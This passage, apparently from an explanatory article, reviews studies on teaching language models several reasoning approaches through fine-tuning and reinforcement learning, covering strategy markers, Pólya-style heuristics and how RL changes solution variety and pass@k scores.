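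Training on the four solutions as a set with random markers scored 2.7 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning, which also used random markers, so most of that gain didn't come from matching. Having all four solutions to a problem contribute to the same training update may have helped. Matching added another 1.4 points on average, though it lowered the science score by 1.9.

The last row of the table includes a short extra stage of reinforcement learning that changes only how the model chooses a marker. A summary on a University of Washington website, *Diverse reasoning traces teach LLMs to make better decisions*, reports gains in single-answer accuracy of 5% to 7% (percentage points), which include this stage. On AIME, nearly all of the gain came before it.

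Set-supervised fine-tuning also worked on a larger dataset, a public set of 93,000 problems with two to four solutions each. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored an average of 2.5 points higher over four tests than the same model with ordinary fine-tuning.

It is less clear that the markers stand for strategies. They do affect the reasoning, since some produced shorter reasoning and lower accuracy than others, whereas markers assigned at random made no consistent difference. But when Jia and colleagues took the four solutions to every problem from the same four sources, one marker became associated with DeepSeek-R1's solutions and another with Gemini's. The model may have learned to imitate each source's style and length. The paper gives an example of different markers leading to different mathematical methods, but it doesn't report how often this happens.

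### Teaching several approaches before reinforcement learning

Developers often follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which can undo the gain in variety, as it did in Lee and colleagues' experiments. RRV and colleagues tested whether teaching a model several approaches before reinforcement learning would help.

They started with about 7,100 GSM8K questions and up to 64 heuristics based on Pólya's, such as working backwards or splitting a problem into parts. For each question and heuristic, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 128 solutions. A program removed the wrong ones, and a separate scoring model picked the solution that best followed the heuristic. RRV and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on its own selected solutions and applied reinforcement learning. These are pass@64 scores averaged over six mathematics tests:

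| Fine-tuning | Before reinforcement learning | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.3 | 44.2 |
| The model's own correct solutions, without heuristics | 46.3 | 45.7 |
| 16 approaches per question | 47.7 | 48.1 |
| 64 approaches per question | 48.2 | 47.6 |

Reinforcement learning alone lowered pass@64 by 2.1 points, but it caused no drop for the model that had already learned 16 approaches. That model had also seen 16 times as many solutions as one trained on a single approach, so RRV and colleagues ran a second experiment with the same number of solutions for each model. They trained one model on 16 approaches to each of 463 questions and another on one solution to each of 7,408 questions. After reinforcement learning, the first model's pass@k was higher at every k, by an average of about 7% in relative terms.

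This result supports including several approaches per problem, but the two sets also differed in how the solutions were prompted. The single solutions were the model's ordinary responses, while the others came from prompts that asked for particular approaches. A fairer comparison would use such prompts for both sets.

RRV and colleagues explain the benefit by analysing one training step. Suppose the next token determines which method the model will use. If the model gives one token a probability of 1 − ε, a reward or penalty for choosing it changes that probability by an amount proportional to ε². If N tokens share the probability equally, the change is proportional to (1/N)(1 − 1/N). With ε = 0.01, the first value is 0.0001, and with N = 2, the second is 0.25. So a model that nearly always starts the same way barely changes when that method fails, while a model that splits its probability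 between two methods can shift towards the better one, because most of the probability that a failed method loses goes to the other. The analysis covers only one step and one choice, so it doesn't predict how much variety will remain at the end of training.

Reinforcement learning also seemed to make the model combine approaches more often. GPT-4o-mini checked one solution to each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems for 64 heuristics. After training on 16 approaches, 7 solutions (23.3%) used more than one heuristic, and after reinforcement learning 17 (56.7%) did. If reinforcement learning also made the solutions longer, GPT-4o-mini had more text in which to find a second heuristic.

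The solutions had to be correct. When RRV and colleagues used varied approaches that led to wrong answers, adding more approaches lowered accuracy, and the models ended up scoring lower than models trained with reinforcement learning alone on all six tests. Du and colleagues found no harm from wrong answers, but their solutions came from a strong reasoning model and probably contained a lot of sound reasoning before the mistake. Solutions that get grade-school arithmetic wrong are probably worse examples.

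Outside mathematics, the largest gain was on story problems about assigning people to teams. Models that had learned 32 approaches scored 39.1%, compared with 23.5% for models trained with reinforcement learning alone. On a similar task about where objects are, the scores were 47.1% and 46.2%. The models trained with reinforcement learning alone had no fine-tuning stage, so these results don't isolate the effect of variety on unfamiliar tasks.

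Ju and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning to two of their fine-tuned models, using AIME problems from earlier years. The average advantage of fine-tuning on three varied solutions per problem rather than one grew from 0.9 to 2.6 points on pass@1 and stayed at about 2.9 points on pass@16. Reinforcement learning may have taught the model which of its methods to use, which would improve its single answers when its attempts vary.

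### Fewer routes, and some new ones

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, 2026) compared Qwen3-14B-Base before and after reinforcement learning on 48,000 mathematics problems. For each of 240 questions, they sampled 16 responses from each version and used a language model to group the responses by "route", meaning how they represent the problem and the main idea they use to solve it. The average number of routes per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, a drop of 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.78).

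Yet 487 of the 3,840 responses after training (12.7%) used a route that didn't appear in the original model's 16 responses to the same question. For example, one programming question asks for places where one pattern occurs near another. All 16 original responses compared the pairs of places directly. After training, 11 of the 16 used binary search, which repeatedly halves the range it has to check.

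The original model may already use a route that is missing from its 16 responses. If it uses a route 2% of the time, there is a 72% chance that 16 responses won't contain it (0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.72). Reinforcement learning could then make a rare route common without creating it. A second set of 16 responses from the original model would also contain some routes missing from the first, and comparing the two sets would show how much of the 12.7% is due to chance.

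The effect on pass@k also varied. Most often, pass@1 rose while pass@1024 fell, especially in mathematics. On BoxNet, a task the original model rarely solved, training raised pass@1 by 6.1 points, to 9.9%, and pass@1024 by 17 points, to 51%. Ziheng Cheng and colleagues explain that making a rare but useful strategy more common raises pass@k, and suppressing such a strategy lowers it, even if the model learns no new strategy.

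They also analyse a simplified model that first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Suppose a new problem is equally similar to five training problems, three solved by completing the square and two by taking the derivative. If fine-tuning continues until the model stops changing, it will always complete the square on the new problem, because more of the examples use that method. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on one solution per problem leads a model to commit to a single method.

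Reinforcement learning rewards any strategy that works, not only the one in the example. If both methods solve all five training problems, the model keeps using them in their original proportions. But if the derivative fails on just one, unlimited training would eliminate it, even if the new problem requires it. Real training stops long before that point, so a strategy that works on fewer problems is more likely to become rare than to disappear.
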